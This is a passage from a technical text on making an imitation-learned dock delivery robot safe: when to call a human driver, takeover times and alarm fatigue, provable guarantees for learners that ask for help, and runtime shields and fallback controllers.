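None of these thresholds is set by limiting how many dangers the trigger may miss. ThriftyDAgger bases its threshold on the person's availability, which is sensible if attention is scarce and failures do little harm. But on the dock, the top 1% of scores would include 500 times as many decisions as there are dangerous departures, and might still include all of the dangerous ones or none.

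*ASkDAgger* instead lets the user choose the share of failures to catch. The system calls a person when the policy's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and also at random for a fraction p of decisions. The random calls reveal failures where the policy was confident, which the threshold alone would miss. A logistic regression estimates the chance of failure at each level of uncertainty, and the system uses these estimates to set the threshold to meet the user's target. If the threshold catches a share s of failures, the random calls raise the total to s + p(1 − s). With p at 20% and a target of 90%, the threshold has to catch 87.5% of failures.

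In a test on handwritten digits, the method closely tracked nine targets. It needs known failures, and the researchers required at least 15 in the robot simulations. The dock robot would need about 3,750 trips to produce 15 dangerous departures. Calling the driver on a random 20% of decisions would also mean 40 interruptions per trip. It would be better to draw the random sample from the logs and have the driver review it afterwards.

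### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold with a guaranteed limit on misses, without assuming any particular relation between the score and the danger.

1. The engineer runs the policy in a simulator, without a trigger, until n trips have ended in a fall.
2. For each of these trips, the engineer notes the highest score before the responder's point of no return.
3. The engineer sorts the n scores and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

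The alarm goes off whenever a score reaches the threshold. If the next trip that would end in a fall comes from the same source as the n simulated ones, the chance that the alarm misses it is at most α. This is because the new trip's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking (ties aside), and the alarm misses it only if it takes one of the lowest k.

For α = 10% and 99 simulated falls, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A limit of 10% requires at least 9 falls, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. The limit holds on average over the sets of falls that the engineer might have collected. With only 9 falls, there is a 13% chance that the true miss rate is above 20%. An owner who wants 95% confidence in a miss rate of 10% or less can use the lowest score among 29 falls as the threshold. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a trigger that always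 fires also satisfies it.

The condition about the source is hard to meet. Scores from the driver's own trips do not meet it, because the policy reaches different states. Scores from the policy's simulated trips meet it if the simulator is accurate. The guarantee then covers the first alarm of a trip, because until that alarm the trip is the same as it would have been without a trigger. After the alarm, the driver steers the robot to a place that the policy might never have reached alone, and hands it back. The simulated trips contain nothing comparable, so the guarantee no longer applies. It also stops applying when the engineer retrains the policy on the driver's corrections.

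Engineers can address this by having the driver finish any trip on which an alarm goes off, and by recalibrating after each retraining. They can also simulate whole trips, including handovers, but then they have to simulate the driver too. In *Robots That Ask for Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) calibrate over whole sequences of decisions for robots that plan with a language model. The robot asks a person when more than one next step remains plausible. Their guarantee also assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. Theorems on learners that ask for help replace this assumption with others.

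### A 90% trigger on the dock

Suppose the dock's trigger catches 90% of dangerous departures in time and raises a false alarm on 1% of decisions. It then reduces the robot's falls from one in 250 trips to one in 2,500, but the driver gets an average of two false alarms per 20-second trip.

If ten robots make 100 trips a day each, there will be about 2,000 false alarms a day and three or four real ones, so about one alarm in 560 is real. There will also be a fall every two and a half days. To reduce falls to one in a million trips, the trigger would have to catch 99.975% of dangerous departures, and conformal calibration at that level requires at least 3,999 simulated falls.

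This calculation assumes that the driver responds correctly to every real alarm. If the driver fails to act on 30% of them, the system prevents only 63% of falls, and the fall rate rises to about one in 680 trips. A better score or threshold can't prevent the falls that happen because the driver didn't act on an alarm.

### How long a person takes

The best measurements of takeover times come from automated driving. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People were faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they were holding a phone or tablet.

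Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds. The dock robot would travel further than the width of the dock in 6.1 seconds.

A designer should plan for slow responses, because many people need longer than the average of 2.7 seconds. People can also take hold of the controls before they are able to steer steadily. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after a period of automated driving.

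The 3 seconds assumed for the map of the dock is therefore reasonable for an attentive driver and optimistic for a distracted one. Even with 3 seconds, a driver can't stop a robot that turns straight towards the edge from the middle of the dock. The driver can help with a slow drift if the trigger detects it early.

The delay matters much less if the robot can stop before handing over control. When MoE-DAgger requests a takeover, the arm holds its position until a person takes over. The dock robot could also brake at every alarm and wait, so only the brake would have to act before the point of no return. The two false alarms per trip would then delay the robot, and the driver could look at the scene before touching the controls. A car in the fast lane of a motorway can't safely stop and wait. A surgical robot can usually hold still, but not for long if the patient is bleeding.

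### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

If a dangerous departure happens once in 250 trips, a driver who watches a single robot continuously will see one about every 83 minutes. People are bad at watching for rare events. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 paper *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported the occasional jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed about 16% of these double-length jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

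People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Neither experiment involved robots, and a robot heading for an edge is easier to notice than a tool in a luggage X-ray. But dangerous departures on the dock occur in far fewer than 1% of decisions, and each is visible for only a few seconds.

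A more reliable policy makes the driver's job harder in this respect. If engineers halve the rate of dangerous departures, the driver waits almost three hours for each one, and has even more reason to expect nothing to happen.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

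The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed, so it did not correctly predict her path. It recognised the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before responding to such an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator received a warning 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a tenth of the average takeover time.

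The operator had been looking down until about a second before the crash. The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while visually distracted by a personal phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators per vehicle from two to one. It could have reviewed recordings of their behaviour, but rarely did.

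Uber relied on a person to watch the road, with an automatic alarm as a weak backup. Each was meant to make up for the other's failures, but in practice neither did. The engineers could accept a delay that suppressed false alarms because the operator was supposed to be watching, but the car almost always drove itself, which made it easy for the operator to stop paying attention.

### Finding these failures in the logs

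An alarm log doesn't record confident errors. To find them, engineers have to start from the falls and near misses, look up the uncertainty scores in the seconds before each one, and count the incidents where the scores stayed below the threshold. Falls are rare, so they should also have the driver review a random sample of decisions that triggered no alarm. *ASkDAgger* makes sensible use of such errors by giving them the highest priority in retraining.

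A late alarm looks like a success if the log records only whether there was an alarm. The log should also record how much time was left before the responder's point of no return when each alarm was raised, and how long the person took to gain control. If the person took longer than the time left, the alarm counts as a miss.

Rules that reduce false alarms often delay real ones. MoE-DAgger requires five high scores in a row, which delays the handover by 0.25 seconds on the arm. On the dock, five decisions take half a second, and the robot travels 50 cm in that time, more than the 35 cm the automatic brake needs. Zhang and Cho also trained a version of their trigger to predict disagreement one second ahead, and report similar results. One second of warning is useful for a brake but too short for a driver who needs three.

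Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alarms that are usually false. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) found that 89% of 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from intensive care were false. On the dock, 99.8% would be false. In Hoque and colleagues' study of three robots, SafeDAgger interrupted participants 22 times per session and ThriftyDAgger 8 times. The robots completed 3.0 tasks with SafeDAgger and 9.2 with ThriftyDAgger, and participants found SafeDAgger more frustrating.

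Fatigue appears in the logs as a change over a shift or several weeks. The driver takes longer to respond, dismisses more alarms without touching the controls, and hands control back sooner. Someone may also have raised the alarm threshold. These signs don't prove fatigue, since a driver who dismisses 99.8% of alarms may be judging them perfectly. The owner can check by staging alarms. An engineer could make the robot drift on purpose at unannounced times in the yard with the painted line, and measure how often the driver stops it before it crosses the line.

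## What can be proved about a learner that asks for help

Conformal calibration limits missed alarms only after an engineer has simulated enough falls. Some theorems require no simulator. They apply to a learner that starts with no knowledge of its task, never restarts, and can ask an expert what to do before it acts. Under certain conditions, its total risk and its need for help both shrink towards zero, but a real dock only partly meets those conditions.

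### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most learning methods that come with a proof work by trying every kind of behaviour. They show where this fails with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which the learner has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a high reward at every later step and the other to a low reward at every later step, and the learner cannot undo either.

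Suppose the learner picks the first action with probability p. If the first action leads to Hell, the learner fails with probability p, and if the second does, it fails with probability 1 − p. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no rule for choosing can guarantee better than an even chance of avoiding Hell. Standing still is a safe alternative only if somebody already knows it is safe, and it means giving up Heaven.

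Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the learner restarts or can make up for any mistake later. A less obvious way is to compare the learner only with the best that anyone could do from its current state. By that measure, a learner in Hell does perfectly, because all its actions there are equally good. Other researchers give the learner knowledge in advance, such as a policy known to be safe.

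A cloned policy gets some knowledge from recordings of the driver. In situations the driver never encountered, it faces the Heaven or Hell problem, where one action leads to a permanently good state and another to a permanently bad one. The policy can't tell which is which, so it needs someone to ask.

### Using the lowest plausible probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents a learner designed for tasks that never restart, even during training. The learner begins with a list of possible models of the expert. Each model assigns a probability to every action, given everything that has happened so far, and has a starting weight that represents how plausible it is. The learner does the following at each decision.

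1. It updates the weights using the actions the expert has chosen. Models that gave those actions high probabilities gain weight.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models above it, where α is a small number set in advance.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns.
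4. It chooses among the actions with these lowest probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over, it asks the expert to choose.

Suppose the dock robot has kept two models of the driver.

| | Turn towards the edge | Go straight | Turn away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Lowest | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.90, so the robot asks the driver 10% of the time. It never turns towards the edge on its own, because model B assigns that action zero probability. If it averaged the two models, it would turn towards the edge 5% of the time.

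As long as the true model of the driver is among those kept, the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action can't be higher than the driver's. The robot's total chance of taking an action, including the times when it asks, is therefore at most 1 + θ times the driver's, where θ is the probability of asking. If θ never exceeded 1% during a trip of 200 decisions, no event could be more than 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, times as likely as with the driver in control. The robot also couldn't cause any event that would be impossible with the driver in control.

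This reasoning assumes that the surroundings respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it. A dock worker who steps back only when the driver is steering would violate that assumption.

### What Cohen and colleagues prove

Let w be the starting weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner keeps the true model throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, which requires guessing w.

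They also limit how often the learner asks. If there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all decisions is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because this total is finite, the learner must ask less and less often, though it may never stop. For example, θ could fall in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the decisions. The learner would then ask about 2,000 times in the first million decisions and about 4,300 times in the next nine million.

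Their result on dangerous events puts an upper limit on the probability of any event as long as the learner keeps the true model. The limit approaches zero as the event's probability under the expert approaches zero. This holds even if the learner starts out knowing nothing and there is no cap on how bad the event could be.

However, the limit falls extremely slowly as the event becomes less likely under the expert. In an easy case with three actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.01 and a single trip of 200 decisions, that probability has to be below about 10⁻⁸⁴⁰⁰ before the limit drops below 1. The theorem therefore supports the design in principle, but a dock owner can't use it to estimate the chance of a fall.

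### The restaurant test

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a small simulated job at a travel agency. An employee chooses restaurants for three clients by specifying four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the employee says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹², or about half a million, possible models of the employee. A client leaves for good once the recommendations clearly don't follow the right probabilities. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one recommendation without a star.

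Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked the employee for help an average of about 487 times per run, or on 1.5% of steps, and no client ever left. Client requests arrive on only about three steps in eight, so the learner asked for help with roughly 4% of them.

After 1,000 steps of one test run, the plausible models assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one recommendation for the second client, and the learner cautiously used the lowest, 0.11.

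These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. The test used α = 10⁻¹⁴, so if all the models started with equal weight, the limit on the sum of θ³ was about 2 × 10⁵⁰. A learner that asked at every step would have reached only 32,768. But losing no clients in 20 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with losing a client in 14% of runs. The list of models also included the true model of the employee by design, which can't be ensured for a human driver.

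### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) replace the list of weighted models with an assumption about similar situations. They define a catastrophe as any harm that nobody can repair. Each decision's payoff is the chance that it avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

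On the dock, one decision in 50,000 is a dangerous departure, so the average payoff is 0.99998. Multiplying this payoff over a million decisions gives a chance of survival of about 2 in a billion. The low-stakes target was unsuitable for the dock for the same reason, since a small average loss can still add up to a large total loss.

The learner never observes the payoffs. A robot that is still on the dock can observe that it didn't fall, but not how likely a fall was. The learner learns only from the expert's answers, and the aim is for its chance of survival to approach the expert's, which may be below 100%.

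The assumption about similar situations is called local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the learner in situation x takes the action the expert would take in a similar situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe in x differs from the expert's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

L can be large near the edge of the dock. A robot moving straight towards the edge at 1 m/s needs 25 cm to stop and covers 10 cm per decision. At 36 cm from the edge, it can continue for one more decision and still stop in time. At 34 cm, it falls if it does the same. The chance of survival drops from 1 to 0 within 2 cm, so L must be at least 50 per metre, and the guarantees weaken in proportion to L.

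### When a limited number of questions is not enough

Local generalisation isn't sufficient by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if a learner asks for help on an ever smaller share of its decisions, there are tasks in which its chance of survival falls to zero as the run gets longer, even though the expert is never in danger.

The proof divides a line of situations into many short sections. In each section, a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is right, so an answer about one section doesn't help in the next. The right action is completely safe, while the wrong one is slightly dangerous, especially in the middle of the section. A learner that has never asked about a section has to guess, and it guesses wrong half the time.

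Suppose a learner faces 100,000 sections, makes a million decisions and asks 10,000 questions. Its questions can cover at most a tenth of the sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. If L is 1, each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 400,000, and the learner's chance of survival is about 32%. With about 32 million sections, a billion decisions and a million questions, the chance is about 2%.

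The number of sections has to grow with the length of the run, so the expert's rule becomes more complicated without limit. Real drivers don't behave like this. A useful guarantee therefore needs a limit on how complicated the expert's policy can be.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

One measure of the complexity of a class of policies is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every combination of two possible actions. Rules of the form "turn away if the edge is closer than x metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule turns away at the larger of two distances and continues at the smaller.

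Plaut and colleagues assume that the expert's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, and that the situations the learner meets are reasonably spread out. If an opponent may choose the situations, Plaut and colleagues need a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner. Even the simple distance rule fails this condition, because the opponent can always choose a distance between the closest distances whose answers the learner knows.

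For tasks with two actions, their algorithm takes the following steps at each decision.

1. It picks a policy from a long list, with a probability proportional to the policy's current weight, and the policy proposes an action.
2. Among the stored answers, it looks for the nearest earlier situation in which the expert chose that same action.
3. If that situation is further away than a set distance, the algorithm asks the expert and follows the answer. It also stores the answer for later comparisons.
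4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The learner asks for help on a random share of decisions, even when the situation is familiar. It then lowers the weights of the policies that would have given a different answer from the one it received.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one. When the learner acts alone, the expert has already chosen the same action in a situation within the set distance. By local generalisation, the harm from a mistake is therefore at most L times that distance.

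In a longer run, the theorem allows more mistakes but the distance is shorter, and the harm per mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows. With a million decisions, and with situations described by one number, the theorem allows roughly 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001 × L. The total is about 0.01 × L, ignoring the theorem's other constants.

In general, let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation and T the number of decisions. The total extra risk shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Since the second exponent is below 1, the share of decisions that need a question goes to zero as T grows.

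A longer run can carry less total risk, even though each extra decision can only add to it, because the engineer sets the distance according to the planned length of the run. A robot intended for a billion decisions is more cautious from the first day than one intended for a million, and asks more questions in total.

### From surviving to doing the job

A delivery robot can avoid falling off the dock by never moving, but then it delivers nothing. The 2026 paper extends the guarantee to reward in environments with irreversible states. Plaut and colleagues start the learner and the expert in the same state and compare the total reward each collects on its own path. If the expert goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the difference in reward counts against the learner at every later step.

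The proof starts with a learner that sees the right answer after every decision, and shows that this learner still works if it sees only a random sample of the answers. It then shows that adding the rule for unfamiliar situations makes the learner avoid catastrophe. Finally, it shows that any learner with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also collects nearly as much reward as the expert, without any change to the algorithm.

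The last step holds because the guarantee has to cover whatever counts as a catastrophe, as long as local generalisation holds. The learner never sees the payoffs, so it can't adapt its behaviour to one definition. Standing still avoids falls and earns nothing, but it wouldn't be safe under every definition. To be safe under all of them, the learner has to reach nearly the same states as the expert, and those states also bring nearly the same reward.

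The shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the total extra risk. Most of this comes from the learner reaching worse states than the expert, since one early error can affect all the remaining decisions. The small remainder comes from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches.

According to Plaut and colleagues, earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so a learner could eventually ask about every one. Their own guarantee covers infinitely many states, which suits a robot that never sees the same camera image twice. The learner can become independent of the expert, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will outperform the expert.

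### A million decisions in 1 and 10 dimensions

The following figures use only the powers of T in the theorems, with T set to one million. The exponents in the 2026 proof are slightly different, at −1/(2n+2) for the extra risk and (2n+1)/(2n+2) for both the number of questions and the lost reward.

| | 1 dimension | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk, 2025 paper | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Questions, 2025 paper | 100,000 | 720,000 |
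| Extra risk, 2026 paper | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Questions, 2026 paper | 32,000 | 530,000 |
| Lost reward, out of 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 530,000 |

The theorems multiply these figures by L, by the complexity of the policy class and by other factors, so the figures are not predictions. The risk limits are also multiplied by the logarithm of T, which is about 14 here. That factor alone raises the ten-dimensional risk limits above 1, where they no longer rule anything out.

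The guarantee weakens with dimension because the learner needs an answer near every situation it might meet. It needs roughly ten answers to have one within about 0.1 of every point on a line of length 1, and roughly ten billion for the same spacing in ten dimensions. The run would have to last 10⁴² decisions to bring the factor of 0.52 down to 0.01.

An engineer could describe the dock robot using only its distance from the edge, heading and speed. With these three dimensions, the 2025 formula gives a risk factor of 0.14 and about 370,000 questions. But leaving out a variable can make dangerous situations look familiar. If the robot learned on a dry day that it could keep moving towards the edge from 60 cm away, the same position would look familiar in the rain, when it needs 1.10 m to stop.

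### Is the expert's policy in a known, learnable class?

All these theorems require the class of candidate policies to include the expert's. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computational model of a human will always differ somewhat from that human. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but haven't proved it.

The class also has to be small enough to search. For a million decisions in one dimension, the 2025 algorithm may need a list of 410,000 policies if the VC dimension is 1, and almost 10¹⁷ if it is 3. The algorithm also has to update the policies on the list. Neural networks have far larger VC dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

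Another difficulty is that their expert always gives the same answer in the same situation, which a human driver does not. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee is slower and less precise, but one advantage is that it allows for an expert who acts partly at random.

The condition that situations be spread out is also hard to satisfy on the dock. It requires that no set of situations be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution, such as a uniform one. Suppose the dock is 6 m by 20 m, and the robot's position at the next decision is predictable to within a 1 cm square. With a uniform reference distribution, 1/σ is then at least 1.2 million, and the limits on both risk and the number of questions depend on 1/σ.

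### Can the robot tell what is similar?

The learner only needs to measure how far its current situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about before. It doesn't need to know L or describe every situation fully in numbers. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to place the two spots far apart.

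Building such a measure requires knowing where the danger begins, which is much of what the learner was supposed to find out. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. They also prove that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without this assumption, even when the expert's policy is simple.

For the dock, engineers could use the map of unrecoverable states to measure how much time the robot has before braking would be too late, given its current speed, load and surface, instead of measuring its distance from the edge in metres. Two positions 60 cm from the edge would then count as different if one was on dry concrete and the other on wet, provided the robot could tell which it was on.

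### Does the answer arrive before the action?

In the proofs, the learner asks for help, receives an answer and then acts, and the situation does not change while it waits. A robot that can stop safely can approximate this, but a person still takes seconds to answer.

In the 2026 algorithm, the learner asks random questions only to improve the weights, and it takes its own action before it sees the answers. In one dimension, these make up most of the 32,000 questions. Only about 1,000 for each possible action, leaving out constants, concern unfamiliar situations, where the learner must wait for an answer. With two actions and three seconds per answer, the robot would wait less than two hours in total during about 28 hours of driving. In ten dimensions, the same calculation gives about 570,000 questions that require waiting, for a total of 475 hours.

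Learners that may act first can ask far fewer questions. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, by Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, studies a learner that commits to an action and then decides whether to ask about it. In the simpler of the paper's two settings, actions don't affect the next situation. If the expert always clearly prefers one action in that setting, the numbers of extra mistakes and questions grow little with the length of the run. With a million candidate models and a preference of at least 50 percentage points, the learner makes on the order of 28 extra mistakes.

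Sekhari and colleagues also extend the method to imitation learning, where actions do affect later situations but each episode starts afresh. They show that asking the expert in this way can be essential when the expert's answers are noisy, because the number of examples needed to learn from recordings alone may then grow exponentially with the length of the task. These results are strong for a task with restarts, but on the dock any of the 28 mistakes could be a fall, and the driver would answer only after it had happened.

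### What an engineer can borrow

The most useful idea for the dock is to compare the proposed action with earlier uses of that action. If the robot proposed a sharp turn towards the edge in a place it had crossed a thousand times, a check for unfamiliar states would not flag the turn. Under the rule from Plaut and colleagues, the robot would look for the nearest place where the driver had made such a turn, find none, and ask for help. This could catch some of the confident errors that ensemble variance misses.

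The driver's recordings can supply the first answers, so the robot doesn't have to ask about every metre of its usual route. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from recorded data could greatly improve their limits, but they leave the proof to future work. The robot should stop before it asks, and the driver can answer the random questions later from the logs.

Engineers with several models of the driver can also use the lowest probability instead of the average. If four models are certain that the driver would go straight and a fifth gives it a 10% chance, the average is 82%. Cohen and colleagues' rule uses the lowest, so it would let the robot go straight on its own only 10% of the time. But five neural networks trained on the same recordings are a poor substitute for a list that contains the true model, and if all five are wrong in the same way, the robot won't ask for help.

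The numerical guarantees don't apply to a neural network with an improvised measure of distance. An engineer who uses these rules with such a network still has to measure how many dangerous actions they miss, either in simulated falls or with the line painted in the yard.

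## Shields and fallback controllers

A robot can ask the driver for help only where it can wait for the answer. After the dock robot passes the driver's point of no return, it depends on its shield and on a fallback controller, which takes over and brakes fully when an action fails the shield's check.

### Checking the fallback before the action

The central rule is to allow an action only if the fallback could still reach safety from the resulting state. Checking only whether the action itself does harm would be useless on the dock. At 1 m/s, the robot would pass that check until it was 10 cm from the edge, and it needs 25 cm to stop.

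At every decision, the dock robot's shield does the following.

1. It predicts the robot's position and speed after 0.1 s of the policy's proposed action.
2. It predicts whether full braking from that point would stop the robot on the dock.
3. If so, it lets the action through. Otherwise, it brakes immediately.

Suppose the robot is 36 cm from the edge and the policy proposes to keep driving straight towards it at 1 m/s. After that action the robot would have 26 cm left and need 25 cm to stop, so the shield allows it. The shield would reject a proposal to speed up to 1.1 m/s, because the robot would then need 30 cm to stop. At the next decision the robot is 26 cm from the edge, and another step at 1 m/s would leave only 16 cm, so the shield brakes and the robot stops 1 cm short of the edge.

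The braking works because the shield allows an action only after finding a way to stop the robot afterwards. If the next action fails the check, the shield uses that stopping plan. If the robot starts somewhere safe and the predictions are right, it never leaves the dock, however bad the policy is. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on such designs, points out that engineers therefore don't have to verify the system again each time they change the policy.

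### Shields built from a formal model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the whole shield before the system runs. The engineer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen, and supplies a simplified, finite-state model of the surroundings. An algorithm then treats the task as a game in which the surroundings make the worst move the model allows, and finds every state from which the controller can still avoid breaking a rule. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states.

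Their worked example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1–2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add up to 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The algorithm derived the 93-litre limit itself, by looking ahead in a game with 602 states.

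A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. The second method suits a cloned policy because it works with a policy that is already fixed. The policy can also rank several actions, and the shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one.

This method blocks an action only if some behaviour consistent with the model could lead to a violation, so it interferes as little as the model permits. But the number of states grows quickly as variables are added. If an engineer divides the dock robot's distance from the edge into 600 steps, its speed into 21 and its heading into 36, the model has about 450,000 states. Adding one worker, who could be in any 10 cm square of a 6 m by 20 m dock, raises this to more than 5 billion.

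### The Simplex switch

The Simplex architecture has an unverified advanced controller, a simpler baseline controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. For the dock robot, these are the cloned policy, the automatic brake and the stopping-distance check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the baseline controller keeps the system within its limits forever. Designers commonly set the switching point by shrinking this set of states by the furthest the system can move in one time step. At a steady 1 m/s, this puts the dock robot's switch at 35 cm, the distance the automatic brake uses.

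The designer also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If the policy regains control as soon as the check passes, the dock robot may brake, creep forward and brake again, which wears out the brakes and makes the load rock. The designer can instead leave the fallback in control until a separate condition holds, such as the robot standing still or the driver releasing it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a system of this type that saved an unconscious pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from above 5,200 m to below 2,400 m in less than ten seconds. The student could not hear the cockpit alarm or the instructor shouting over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 900 m above the ground.

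Its designers also had to keep pilots from switching it off. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably do that after a single needless pull-up. The designers had pilots dive at the ground and recover when they felt they had to, and concluded that the system wouldn't be a nuisance if it acted with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The dock's shield acts with at most a tenth of a second to spare, which keeps it from stepping in too early but leaves little room for errors in its predictions.

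Simplex normally requires engineers to prove in advance that the baseline controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with runtime checks, which lets them use even a neural network as the baseline. Their method prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

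The switch itself must keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. That protection is lost if an operating system crash stops the decision module or the baseline controller. The dock robot's shield should therefore run on its own processor, with a brake that engages when the signal from that processor stops.

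### Model predictive shielding

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) checks recoverability at each decision instead of mapping the recoverable states in advance. It simulates the proposed action and then up to N steps of the fallback. It allows the action if the simulated robot breaks no rule and reaches a state where it can safely remain, such as standing still. The dock check is a simple case of this method.

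The limit N restricts how fast the robot can go. Braking from 1 m/s takes five steps, and confirming that the robot has stopped takes one more. With N = 6, the shield would reject any speed above 1 m/s, even in the middle of the dock, because it couldn't simulate the whole stop. This makes the robot slow but not unsafe. The engineer can also set a time limit on the computation and treat an unfinished check as a failure.

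Bastani splits the fallback into a part that brings the robot to rest and a part that keeps it there. A walking robot, for instance, needs one controller to stop running and another to stay upright. Engineers can train the first part by trial and error in a simulator without proving that it always works. If it performs badly, fewer actions pass the check and the robot becomes more cautious.

Bastani's proof assumes that the simulation predicts the robot's motion exactly and that the sensors locate every obstacle correctly. Later versions relax the first assumption. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) requires the robot to be safe in every state that disturbances could push it into around the predicted path. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns a motion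 model from data and requires only that the fallback succeed with high probability.

A high probability of safety at each step can still give a weak guarantee for a whole trip, because the proof adds up the permitted chances of failure. If the shield allows a 0.01% chance of failure at each decision, the limit for a trip of 200 decisions is 2%, which is higher than the 0.4% of trips on which the dock robot falls without a shield. The true risk with the shield may be far below that limit, but guaranteeing at most one fall in a million trips would require a tolerance of 5 in a billion at each decision.

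### Control barrier functions

The shields described so far let the policy's action through unchanged or replace it completely. A control barrier function adjusts the action gradually instead. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h of the state x that is positive where the system is safe, zero on the boundary and negative outside. An action u is acceptable if

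ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

- h(x) is the remaining safety margin.
- ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which the margin changes if the system takes action u. It has a part due to the motion the system already has and a part that the action controls.
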